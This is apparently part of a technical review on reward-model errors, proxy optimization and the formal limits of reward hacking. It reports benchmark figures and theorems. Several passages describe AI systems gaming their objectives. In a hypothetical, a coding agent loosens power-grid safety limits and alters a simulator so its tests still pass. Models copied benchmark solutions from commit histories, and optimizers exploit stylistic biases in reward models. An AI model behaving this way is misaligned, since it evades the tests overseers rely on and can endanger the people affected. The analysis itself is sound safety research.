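Other bounds measure coverage for the particular policy that optimization produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward that a policy earns. The bound combines the reward model's error on its training data with a coefficient that grows as the policy moves away from those data. It does not apply if the policy produces outputs that have zero probability under the training distribution.

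The simplest bound of this kind multiplies the root-mean-square error on the training data by the root-mean-square ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. For the spiked proxy under unlimited optimization, the error is about 0.032 and the ratio is about 32. Their product is 1, which is exactly how much the proxy overrates the chosen output. In other cases the actual gap may be much smaller than the bound, which is only an upper limit.

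Regularization limits how far the policy can move, commonly by penalizing its KL divergence from the starting system. Suppose the starting system produces a disastrous output once in 1,000 times. To produce it every time, the policy would have to move by about 10 bits. With a limit of 2 bits, it could produce the disastrous output at most 29% of the time, however highly the reward model scored it. If the starting rate were one in a million, the maximum would be 13%. Regularization therefore protects more against rarer outputs, though a 13% chance of disaster is still unsafe.

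Whether this protects against errors in the reward model depends on which examples people labeled. If an output is rare in the labeled data but common in the starting system, even a small move is enough to exploit the error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret measured in true reward minus the KL penalty. The bound depends on the reward model's error on the labeled examples and on a factor for how poorly those examples cover the relevant policies. This factor can be arbitrarily large even with the penalty.

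### Which units can be measured

The largest difference and the STARC distance are each enough to bound the loss, at least in the settings where the proofs apply. Average error bounds the loss only when combined with coverage. Shares of states, correlations and counts of attributes give no comparable guarantee.

The units that offer the least protection are the easiest to measure. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the proxy is wrong on fewer than about 0.1% of outputs from the same source, but they learn nothing about how large the remaining errors are. To find the largest error, they would have to check every output or know something about how the proxy behaves on the outputs they didn't check.

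STARC distances can be computed exactly in small environments, but estimates in larger ones can be poor. Skalse and colleagues estimated one for a simulated robot arm with a continuous range of positions. They got about 0.90 for the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance was zero. For the true reward and the same reward with its sign reversed, they got 1.71. The estimates ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but their sizes were unreliable.

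All these comparisons also need the true objective, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in from a large set of human judgments and measuring other reward functions against it. A reward function's distance from the true objective is then at most its measured distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's error, but someone still has to establish how large that error is.

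A more useful measurement is the proxy's error on the optimized system's outputs. A random check of 100 of the 1,000 outputs would miss the spiked proxy's mistake 90% of the time, but checking the one output the optimizer chose would reveal it. This measurement requires running the optimization first, in a setting where people can inspect the results before they cause harm. More optimization could also lead to a different output that nobody has checked.

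## How large the error is in learned reward models

Developers can rarely check every output of an optimized system, so they usually measure a reward model's error by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Recent figures for strong reward models mostly fall between 75% and 95%. How much specification error these figures imply depends on what causes the mistakes, but pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish between some causes and doesn't detect others.

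### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two responses into a predicted choice. In the standard form, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also use, a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when one response leads by 1 point, and 88% when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). This penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

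The fitted scores reflect how often people choose a response, not how much better it is. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 0.4 points, whether those raters think A is slightly or vastly better.

A reward model's scores can differ from the true objective for four reasons. The dataset may be too small to determine the scores. The labels may be noisy, meaning that the same person might choose differently on another day. The model may later score responses unlike those it learned from, which is called distribution shift. In a quick comparison, people may also prefer a response that they would not endorse on reflection.

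Developers usually estimate a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. A small dataset and noisy labels both lower this accuracy. Distribution shift doesn't lower it, because the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs. Judgments that people would reject on reflection don't lower it either, because the held-out labels contain the same judgments.

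A shortage of data is the easiest problem to diagnose, because developers can add data and see whether accuracy rises. When Malik and colleagues combined two preference datasets, average performance improved for every base model they tried. But the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

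### Benchmark scores and distribution shift

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most of them, a reward model scores four responses and passes if it scores the one correct response highest, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The best model that Malik and colleagues tested, from the open family introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognizing on-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u.

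Two other benchmarks use pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle differences in content despite differences in length and formatting. JudgeBench has 620 pairs that emphasize factual and logical correctness (*Diffusion Reward Models*, 2026). Among newer evaluations, *Skill-RM* (2026) and *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compare models on all three benchmarks, and *PRMB* (2026) covers counseling conversations.

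| Benchmark | Model | Score | Guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best of four | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 87.6% | 25% | *CLM-as-a-Judge* |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 95.0% | 50% | *CLM-as-a-Judge* |
| RM-Bench | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 50% | *Skill-RM* |
| JudgeBench | Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-122B | 85.2% | 50% | *Skill-RM* |
| Counseling, pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 50% | *PRMB* |

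Differences of a few points mean little. What appears to be the same Skywork model scored 84.1% in one evaluation on RewardBench 2 and 87.6% in another, and 80.0% and 76.4% on JudgeBench.

Reward models also make systematic mistakes that average scores don't show. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style. According to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 88.9% on the easy part and 42.1% on the hard part, which is below chance. A newer one with 8 billion parameters scored 91.9% and 70.1%. Both evidently score answers higher for good formatting, and a system trained on their scores could exploit that.

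A high score on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee accuracy on other tasks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2, ranked only 73.1% of the counseling pairs correctly, while a smaller model from the same series, with 0.6 billion parameters, ranked 76.0% correctly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on an existing dataset was 76.2% accurate on responses from that dataset but only 58.7% accurate on responses from the language model it was about to train. The second figure matters more because the reward model scores that language model's responses during training. Accuracy here means agreement with ArmoRM, a strong reward model that stood in for the true objective and labeled all the pairs of responses.

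ArmoRM supplied every label, so noisy annotators can't explain this drop. Part of it comes from harder comparisons, since two samples from one language model are often similar in quality. A reward model trained entirely on such samples still reached only 66.0% on them, so better-matched training data recovered about 7 of the 17.5 points.

### Disagreement between people

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%).

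How often people agree with their own earlier choices limits the accuracy a reward model can score on their labels. Suppose a person picks the response they really prefer with probability q, and slips are independent between sessions. Their choices on the same pair in two sessions then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 68% implies that q is 80%. If some pairs are harder than others, the average q is lower still. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted everyone's stable preferences could therefore match no more than about 80% of these labels.

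By the same reasoning, noisy labels can make a good model look inaccurate. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly will appear to be 77% accurate. Random errors also harm training less than a low score suggests, because they tend to cancel out in a large dataset. Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise that reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and reward models trained on them still improved with more data in roughly the same way. Mistakes that most annotators share don't cancel out, and a model that learns them is marked correct when it repeats them on held-out pairs.

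Agreement between different people is also limited. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people judge each of 400 pairs in dementia care and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement comes from people consistently wanting different things rather than from noise, and no single score can represent two people who do.

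Better procedures can make labels more consistent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports two measures of agreement. On the higher one, people working without AI tools reached 81%, language models alone reached 75%, and language models guided by human curation and retrieved examples reached 93%.

### AI judges and automated tests

Many training pipelines use a language model instead of human annotators. In the dementia-care study, the AI judge's preference matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs. AI judges can also decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The best judge in *OSReward* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just below the 90% that developers commonly want before they use a judge for training.

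Errors can compound when one model learns from another. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a large judge to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, and it was right 79% of the time. A smaller judge then learned from the large judge's verdicts and matched 83.2% of them. These two figures imply only that the smaller judge could agree with the votes on anywhere from 62% to 96% of pairs, depending on whether its mistakes add to the large judge's or cancel them. If the two judges' mistakes were independent, it would agree on 69%.

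Automated tests also contain errors, though they seem more objective. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark in which a language model adds a feature to a real software project and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Five months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for a contaminated benchmark.

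An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. Neither figure includes broken tasks that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

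The share of broken tasks can differ from the share of wrong grades. Frontier models reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The kind of fault also matters, because overly strict tests and missing instructions cause graders to reject correct work, which wastes effort and distorts training, while tests that check too little accept incomplete work, which an optimizer can learn to produce more often. The engineers found these lenient tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%.

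A correct test can still reward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories instead of solving the tasks.

### From accuracy to correlation

Formal models of optimization usually describe a proxy by its correlation ρ with the true objective, so it helps to convert accuracy into correlation. Suppose that true and proxy scores are jointly normal. For two responses drawn at random, the difference in true scores and the difference in proxy scores also have correlation ρ. The proxy ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign.

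On a graph with one difference on each axis, correct rankings fall in two opposite quadrants. Rescaling the graph to make the distribution circular turns each of these quadrants into a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). The probability of a correct ranking is the share of the circle that the two wedges cover:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Solving for the correlation gives ρ = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

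| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Variation in true scores explained (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 98% |

By this formula, the drop from 76.2% to 58.7% in the experiment by Razin and colleagues corresponds to a fall in correlation from 0.73 to 0.27. Under the normal model, a response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average has an expected true score ρz standard deviations above average. With a reward model that is 75% accurate, the true gain would then be 71% of the apparent gain, however hard the system optimized.

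That prediction assumes that the normal distribution holds among the most extreme outputs, and accuracy provides almost no evidence about those. The spiked proxy from the earlier example misranks only the pairs that contain its one overrated output, so its accuracy is 99.8%. The formula converts this to a correlation above 0.9999, but the actual correlation is 0.994. The proxy still loses all the value under unlimited optimization.

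The conversion can also fail for ordinary outputs. It assumes random pairs, but benchmark designers often choose pairs with an obvious difference, which raises accuracy, or a subtle one, which lowers it. It also doesn't apply to best-of-four scores, because the correct response has to score higher than three others. If a reward model ranks the correct response above each alternative 95% of the time and the comparisons are independent, it ranks that response above all three only 86% of the time, close to the 87.6% in the table of benchmark scores.

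Noisy labels also distort the result. If a reward model is 95% accurate but noisy labels make it appear 77% accurate, its correlation under the normal model is 0.99, but the formula gives 0.75 because it uses the apparent accuracy.

Ties are another complication, because actual judges often give them even though continuous scores never tie. On *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos, VisionReward returned a tie on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if they are left out.

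### Accuracy and the quality of the trained system

More accurate reward models often don't produce better systems, so accuracy doesn't measure the error that matters for training. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a system is likely to produce. The system then gets almost no signal about which responses to produce more often. They call the spread of these scores reward variance. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance.

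One experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using five learned reward models and a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative figure is partly due to the sixth reward model, which was designed to be accurate but to produce slow improvement. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results concern the speed of early improvement. The more accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward with less change from the starting language model.

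Some errors can help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that training can stall around mediocre responses if the system already produces them more often than excellent ones. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre responses low scores can prevent this.

They also prove that errors on very rare responses have a negligible effect during a limited amount of training. This partly protects against spikes, since a disastrous response may never become common if the system almost never produces it at the start. But their guarantee requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a response rare enough to be safe in a short run may not be safe in a long one.

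Accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness better when the model only selects among existing responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses from the same system, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good systems, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they were built on a different base model from the system being trained.

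Other experiments also found that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the quality of systems trained with it, although results vary by benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse systems. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of trained systems, while accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and training results, but the models it compared were all between 73% and 76% accurate, a range so narrow that any relationship would be hard to detect. A score that also took account of the models' reasons for their judgments had a correlation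 of 0.95 with training results.

Raychev and colleagues report the most direct reversal. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered immediately, but the immediate judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the large judge. Reasoning itself may not be responsible, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The large judge also answers immediately, and it may give higher ratings to writers trained by similar judges. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

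### What ensembles miss

Developers can estimate a reward model's error without more human labels by training several models, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their scores differ. Where the models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, and a cautious developer can lower the reward. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles can reduce the harm from overoptimization.

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can be used to detect only the errors they don't share. Suppose five reward models all overrate long answers by 1 point, and each also makes its own random error of about 0.2 points. Their scores will differ by only a few tenths of a point, so they will seem quite reliable. Averaging the scores reduces the random error to about 0.09 points but leaves the 1-point error in place. Models that share training data, annotators or a base model are likely to share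 such errors.

AI annotators show the same pattern. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while their agreement with people was often closer to 80%. If we use 90% and 80% as round figures and ignore ties, two AI judges that made independent mistakes would agree only 68% of the time. At 90% agreement, both would disagree with the human label on 15% of pairs, and only one would on another 10%. When one judge disagreed with the human label, the other would therefore make the same mistake three times out of four.

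Testing an ensemble's confidence against ordinary preference labels doesn't reveal errors that the models share with the annotators. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates reward models that give a range for each score, and favors those that are both confident and correct. It counts a ranking as correct if it matches the label, so a model that confidently makes the same error as the annotators is counted as confident and correct.

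### Judgments people would not endorse on reflection

Every figure above compares a reward model with a vote, a quick choice, a test or another model, none of which is the true objective. For example, someone who prefers a flattering answer today might reject it after learning that it was misleading. There is no gold standard for measuring this kind of error, because further thought could overturn even a careful judgment. People may also disagree about what kind of reflection should settle the question.

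Careful review can expose some of these mistakes. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro rejected many tests that other developers had relied on, but they had working code and a reference solution to check against. Reviewers have nothing comparable when they judge how much honesty should matter relative to kindness, or a person's present wishes relative to their later ones.

Benchmark designers often remove the cases where this error is most likely to appear. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept a label only if two AI judges agreed on it, and they made the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about the right response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. These choices make the labels more reliable, but the resulting accuracy is less informative about contested values.

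Correlations show how much the gap could matter. Let ρ be the correlation between a reward model and people's immediate judgments, and let c be the correlation between those judgments and the ones they would endorse on reflection. The reward model's correlation with the reflective judgments can lie anywhere in the range

ρc ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − c²)).

If ρ is 0.95, which corresponds to 90% accuracy, and c is 0.8, the result is between 0.57 and 0.95. With 100% accuracy in predicting immediate judgments, it would be exactly 0.8. Nobody has measured c, so the value of 0.8 used for it here is only an illustration.

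## Models in which a small error destroys the value

Pairwise accuracy reveals little about the outputs a strong optimizer would choose, so the case for value fragility relies mainly on mathematical models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out something people value. Cross and colleagues study proxies that score a few states wrongly or trade goods off at the wrong rate, and Marklund and colleagues study proxies that contain too little information about what people want. All three groups prove that optimization can ruin the outcome, but how much value is lost depends on the assumptions in their models.

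### Attributes that compete for resources

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, more of any attribute is better, but each one uses resources, so a budget limits which combinations are feasible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The proxy rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one.

Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest level. Suppose an ignored attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly doesn't change the proxy score but frees some resources, and spending those on an attribute in the proxy raises the score, so the state didn't maximize the proxy. This argument works for any search method, however important the ignored attribute is to people.

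How much value this destroys depends on how low the ignored attribute can go. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y and the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each and is worth about 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness pushes beauty to its minimum, which Neth sets at 0. The table repeats the calculation for lower minimums and measures retained value relative to the state where x and y are both 0.

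| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | True value | Retained value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 64% |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 49% |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −10% |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −85% |

Between the first row and the last, the optimizer trades 10 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because the proxy gives no weight to beauty.

The second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalizes the pattern under a condition called compactness. The condition holds if, for any level of value, the feasible combinations of attributes that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded region, so that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. In that case, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails,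 some incomplete proxy can be optimized along a path on which true value keeps returning to a fixed level.

Compactness is plausible when extra units of each attribute add less and less value for the resources they use. It fails when one attribute always adds more value than the others for the same resources. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Moving one unit of resources from x to y adds 1 to true value, so the incomplete proxy leads to the best state.

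Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy made of any two of the attributes at first raises true value and later lowers it.

The loss in this example has a limit, though. The best state has 5 of each of the four attributes and is worth 20. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, the optimizer ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is 71% of the best state's value, measured from a state with none of the four. A proxy with one attribute retains 50%, and a proxy with three retains 87%. The optimizer doesn't push the omitted attributes below zero because the budget depends on squares, so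 negative amounts would use up resources instead of freeing them. An outcome can therefore be worse than the starting point and still retain most of the achievable value.

### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the attributes have realistic minimums. Suppose beauty can't fall below 0. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, optimizing for happiness raises true value from 4 to 4.25, but if it starts with 3 units of each, true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

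Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every true objective that has a worst possible value. Neth considers an S-shaped function of the same total, 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The compactness condition does not hold here, but the optimizer still gives up all the beauty.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best states keep some ignored attribute above its minimum, and it guarantees only that optimizing the proxy won't reach the best outcome.

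These conditions are more plausible than compactness, but they don't determine how much value survives. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. In the happiness example, the original sum and the S-shaped function rank all states in the same order, and the optimizer reaches the same final state under both. Measured from x = y = 0, that state retains 64% of the value under the sum and 97% under the S-shaped function. To show that value is fragile, one would also have to know how much worse the lower-ranked states are.

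Neth also criticizes the model for covering only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy could include every attribute but combine them by too simple a formula, such as an unweighted sum. It could also reward something that people don't value but that usually accompanies something they do. The first theorem extends to this case. If people want x, the proxy rewards y, and the two compete for resources, optimization drives x to its minimum, however closely they were correlated before.

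Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can prevent the collapse. If the agent holds every ignored attribute fixed, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use. If the agent holds the others constant, the world converges on the best state. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and know how much it matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest policy is to stop the agent when things get worse, but people may not notice a decline in time or know what caused it.

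### A few wrongly scored states

Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any procedure that never lowers the average score as the pressure k increases, and that puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring states as k grows without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic only if every such optimizer, from every starting distribution that gives each state a nonzero probability, drives true value down to that of the worst state.

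In their first model, the world has finitely many states, and both functions score each state between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the two functions disagree on at most a share β of the states. If people score every available state below 1, a single error is enough to destroy the value, as when the railway agent scored the collision at 1.

Perfect states provide some protection. If the true objective takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

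β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

With 99 perfect states among 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,000, or 10%. The proxy can't score the worst state above 1, so any perfect state that kept its score would tie with it, and some optimizers would end up at the perfect state. To guarantee the worst outcome, the proxy must underrate all 99 perfect states and overrate the worst one.

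An error rate below 10% is not necessarily safe. Suppose the proxy's only error is to give the worst state, which is worth 0, a score of 1. That state then ties with the 99 perfect ones. An optimizer that divides its probability evenly among all 100 retains 99% of the value, while one that always picks the worst state retains nothing. The result depends on how the optimizer breaks ties, so the proxy and its error rate are not enough to determine it.

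The protection also depends on the ceiling, because a single error would again be catastrophic if the proxy could score a state at 1.1. Reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula have no ceiling on their scores, so developers can't rely on the more lenient threshold. Developers also can't make β small enough to exclude every error when there are many states. A railway junction with 20 two-way switches has just over a million settings, so one wrong score is an error rate of about 0.0001%.

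### Spikes in a continuous world

In the second model by Cross and colleagues, the state of the world is a point in a space with n dimensions, each running from 0 to 1. The coordinates could represent the positions of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. On a sampled state, the two functions differ by more than a tolerance α with probability below β.

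A catastrophic proxy exists for every true objective and every positive α and β. Its score follows the true objective almost everywhere but rises to 1 in a thin spike at the worst state. The proxy must also score the original peak slightly lower, so that the spike is the only maximum, but a reduction smaller than α doesn't count as a disagreement. Making the spike thin enough keeps the probability of disagreement below β.

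Testing the worst state helps very little. If the researchers sampled only that state, the proxy would have to score it correctly, but the spike could be at a nearby state where true value is nearly as low.

Cross and colleagues concede that this proxy is "not particularly natural" and that they prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But the spike doesn't have to be thin to pass. In a world with 100 dimensions, a bump that spans half the range of every dimension occupies less than one part in 10³⁰ of the space. A test on random states can therefore miss a broad, smooth error as easily as a thin one. An optimizer starting from a uniform distribution would need a KL divergence of 100 bits to concentrate on that bump, which may be far more than a lightly optimized system reaches.

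### Wrong trade-offs

The third model by Cross and colleagues fills the gap that Neth identified, because its proxies rise with every attribute that people value but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rate. Optimization then leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases. No resources are wasted, but people may like the resulting state much less than others on the frontier.

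When the feasible set is bounded, a proxy of this kind can force true value down to its minimum on the frontier, but no lower. The proof constructs, for any frontier point, a proxy that has its only maximum there.

The earlier example with true value 2a + b shows the difference between one wrong rate and the worst possible one. If a² + b² cannot exceed 1, maximizing the proxy a + 2b retains 80% of the value. The point on the frontier with the lowest true value, a = 0 and b = 1, retains 45%. A proxy that leads there still rewards a, but so weakly at low levels that giving up b for it never raises the proxy's score. If a and b can each reach 1 independently, the frontier is a single point, and an error in the trade-offs loses no value.

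With more attributes the floor can be much lower. Suppose true value is the sum of n nonnegative attributes whose squares can add up to at most 1. The best state is worth √n and the worst point on the frontier is worth 1, so the worst proxy retains 1/√n of the value. That is 50% for 4 attributes and 10% for 100. If the attributes themselves could add up to at most 1, every point on the frontier would be worth the same, and the worst proxy would retain 100% regardless of n.

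The result is even worse if value requires all the attributes together, like the digits in Yudkowsky's phone number. A frontier state that lacks one of them is then worth almost nothing, and some proxy leads to it. Given the theorem, the dispute about fragility is therefore about whether the frontier contains states that people would consider nearly worthless.

Even the worst trade-offs rarely lead to the worst state. That can happen only if some feasible state is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one attribute than each of the other feasible states. A rhombus-shaped feasible set can have such a corner, but Cross and colleagues describe the requirement as not very natural. It isn't met if people could leave the world empty of everything they value, because every other state is at least as good as the empty one on every attribute.

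### Proxies that never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. Hardly any proxy meets this condition if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random. The proxy must either be equivalent to the true objective, or one of the two reward functions must be constant. A constant proxy gives the agent nothing to pursue.

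The requirement is very strict because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true values 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks all three correctly, but it misranks a guaranteed B against a gamble that gives A 55% of the time and C otherwise. Moving from the gamble to B raises the expected proxy score from 0.55 to 0.6 and lowers the expected true value from 0.55 to 0.5.

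That makes the proxy hackable, but the harm is only 0.05, and an unlimited optimizer would choose A and lose nothing. Hackability is therefore poor evidence of fragility. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the standard as too restrictive and argues that a definition of reward hacking should specify a threshold that true reward must fall below.

The impossibility also disappears when the agent has fewer options. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for policies without randomness and for any finite set of policies. In the example, the proxy is unhackable if the agent must choose A, B or C without randomizing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best for a repaired proxy. It proves, under its assumptions, that the repaired proxy is not hackable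 relative to that pair.

### Information needed for a safe objective

The third group of results assumes incomplete knowledge of people's preferences instead of a particular mistake in the objective. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about those preferences a fixed objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its objective rewards fewer power outages and code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch either loophole once they knew of it, but they can't list every loophole in advance.

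Their lower bound is D/p. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and D compares the safety threshold with a lower reference, which is the value of optimizing an unrelated objective plus half the standard deviation of that value.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a lower reference of 0.001,

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits.

| Lower reference | Attainability | Minimum information |
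|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Certain | 4 bits |
| 0.001 | One in a million | 4 million bits (0.5 megabytes) |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.001 | One in a trillion | 4 trillion bits (0.5 terabytes) |

Making the lower reference a thousand times smaller only slightly more than doubles the number of bits required, while making attainability a million times smaller multiplies it by a million. Four million bits would take at least 4 million choices between two outputs, which a large company could collect. Four trillion bits would take nearly 500 choices from every person alive. But the bound counts information from any source, so an objective could also draw on what people have written about their preferences.

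A simplified case shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. For the agent to do well, the objective must rank a safe outcome first in the attainable group. Achieving this half the time takes about 4 bits of information per group, or about 4 million bits in total.

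In this simplified case, a small error in the objective loses only a small part of the value. An objective that placed a safe outcome first in 900,000 of the million groups would retain about 90% of the value. Picking out a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits per group, so securing the full value would take roughly 10 million bits. With only 100,000 bits, the designer could cover about 10,000 groups and retain about 1% of the value, and the theorem allows at most 3%. The value is low because there are so many groups that the designer can specify safe outcomes for only a tiny share of them.

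### Independence between outcomes

The size of the bound depends heavily on the assumption that values are independent across outcomes. Suppose instead that each outcome has 1,000 yes-or-no features and is safe exactly when 10 particular features have the right values. About one outcome in 1,000 is safe, as before. Specifying which 10 features matter, and which value each must have, takes only about 88 bits. An objective with those 88 bits identifies every safe outcome, however unlikely each is to be attainable. By comparison, the minimum is 4 million bits when values are independent and attainability is one in a million.

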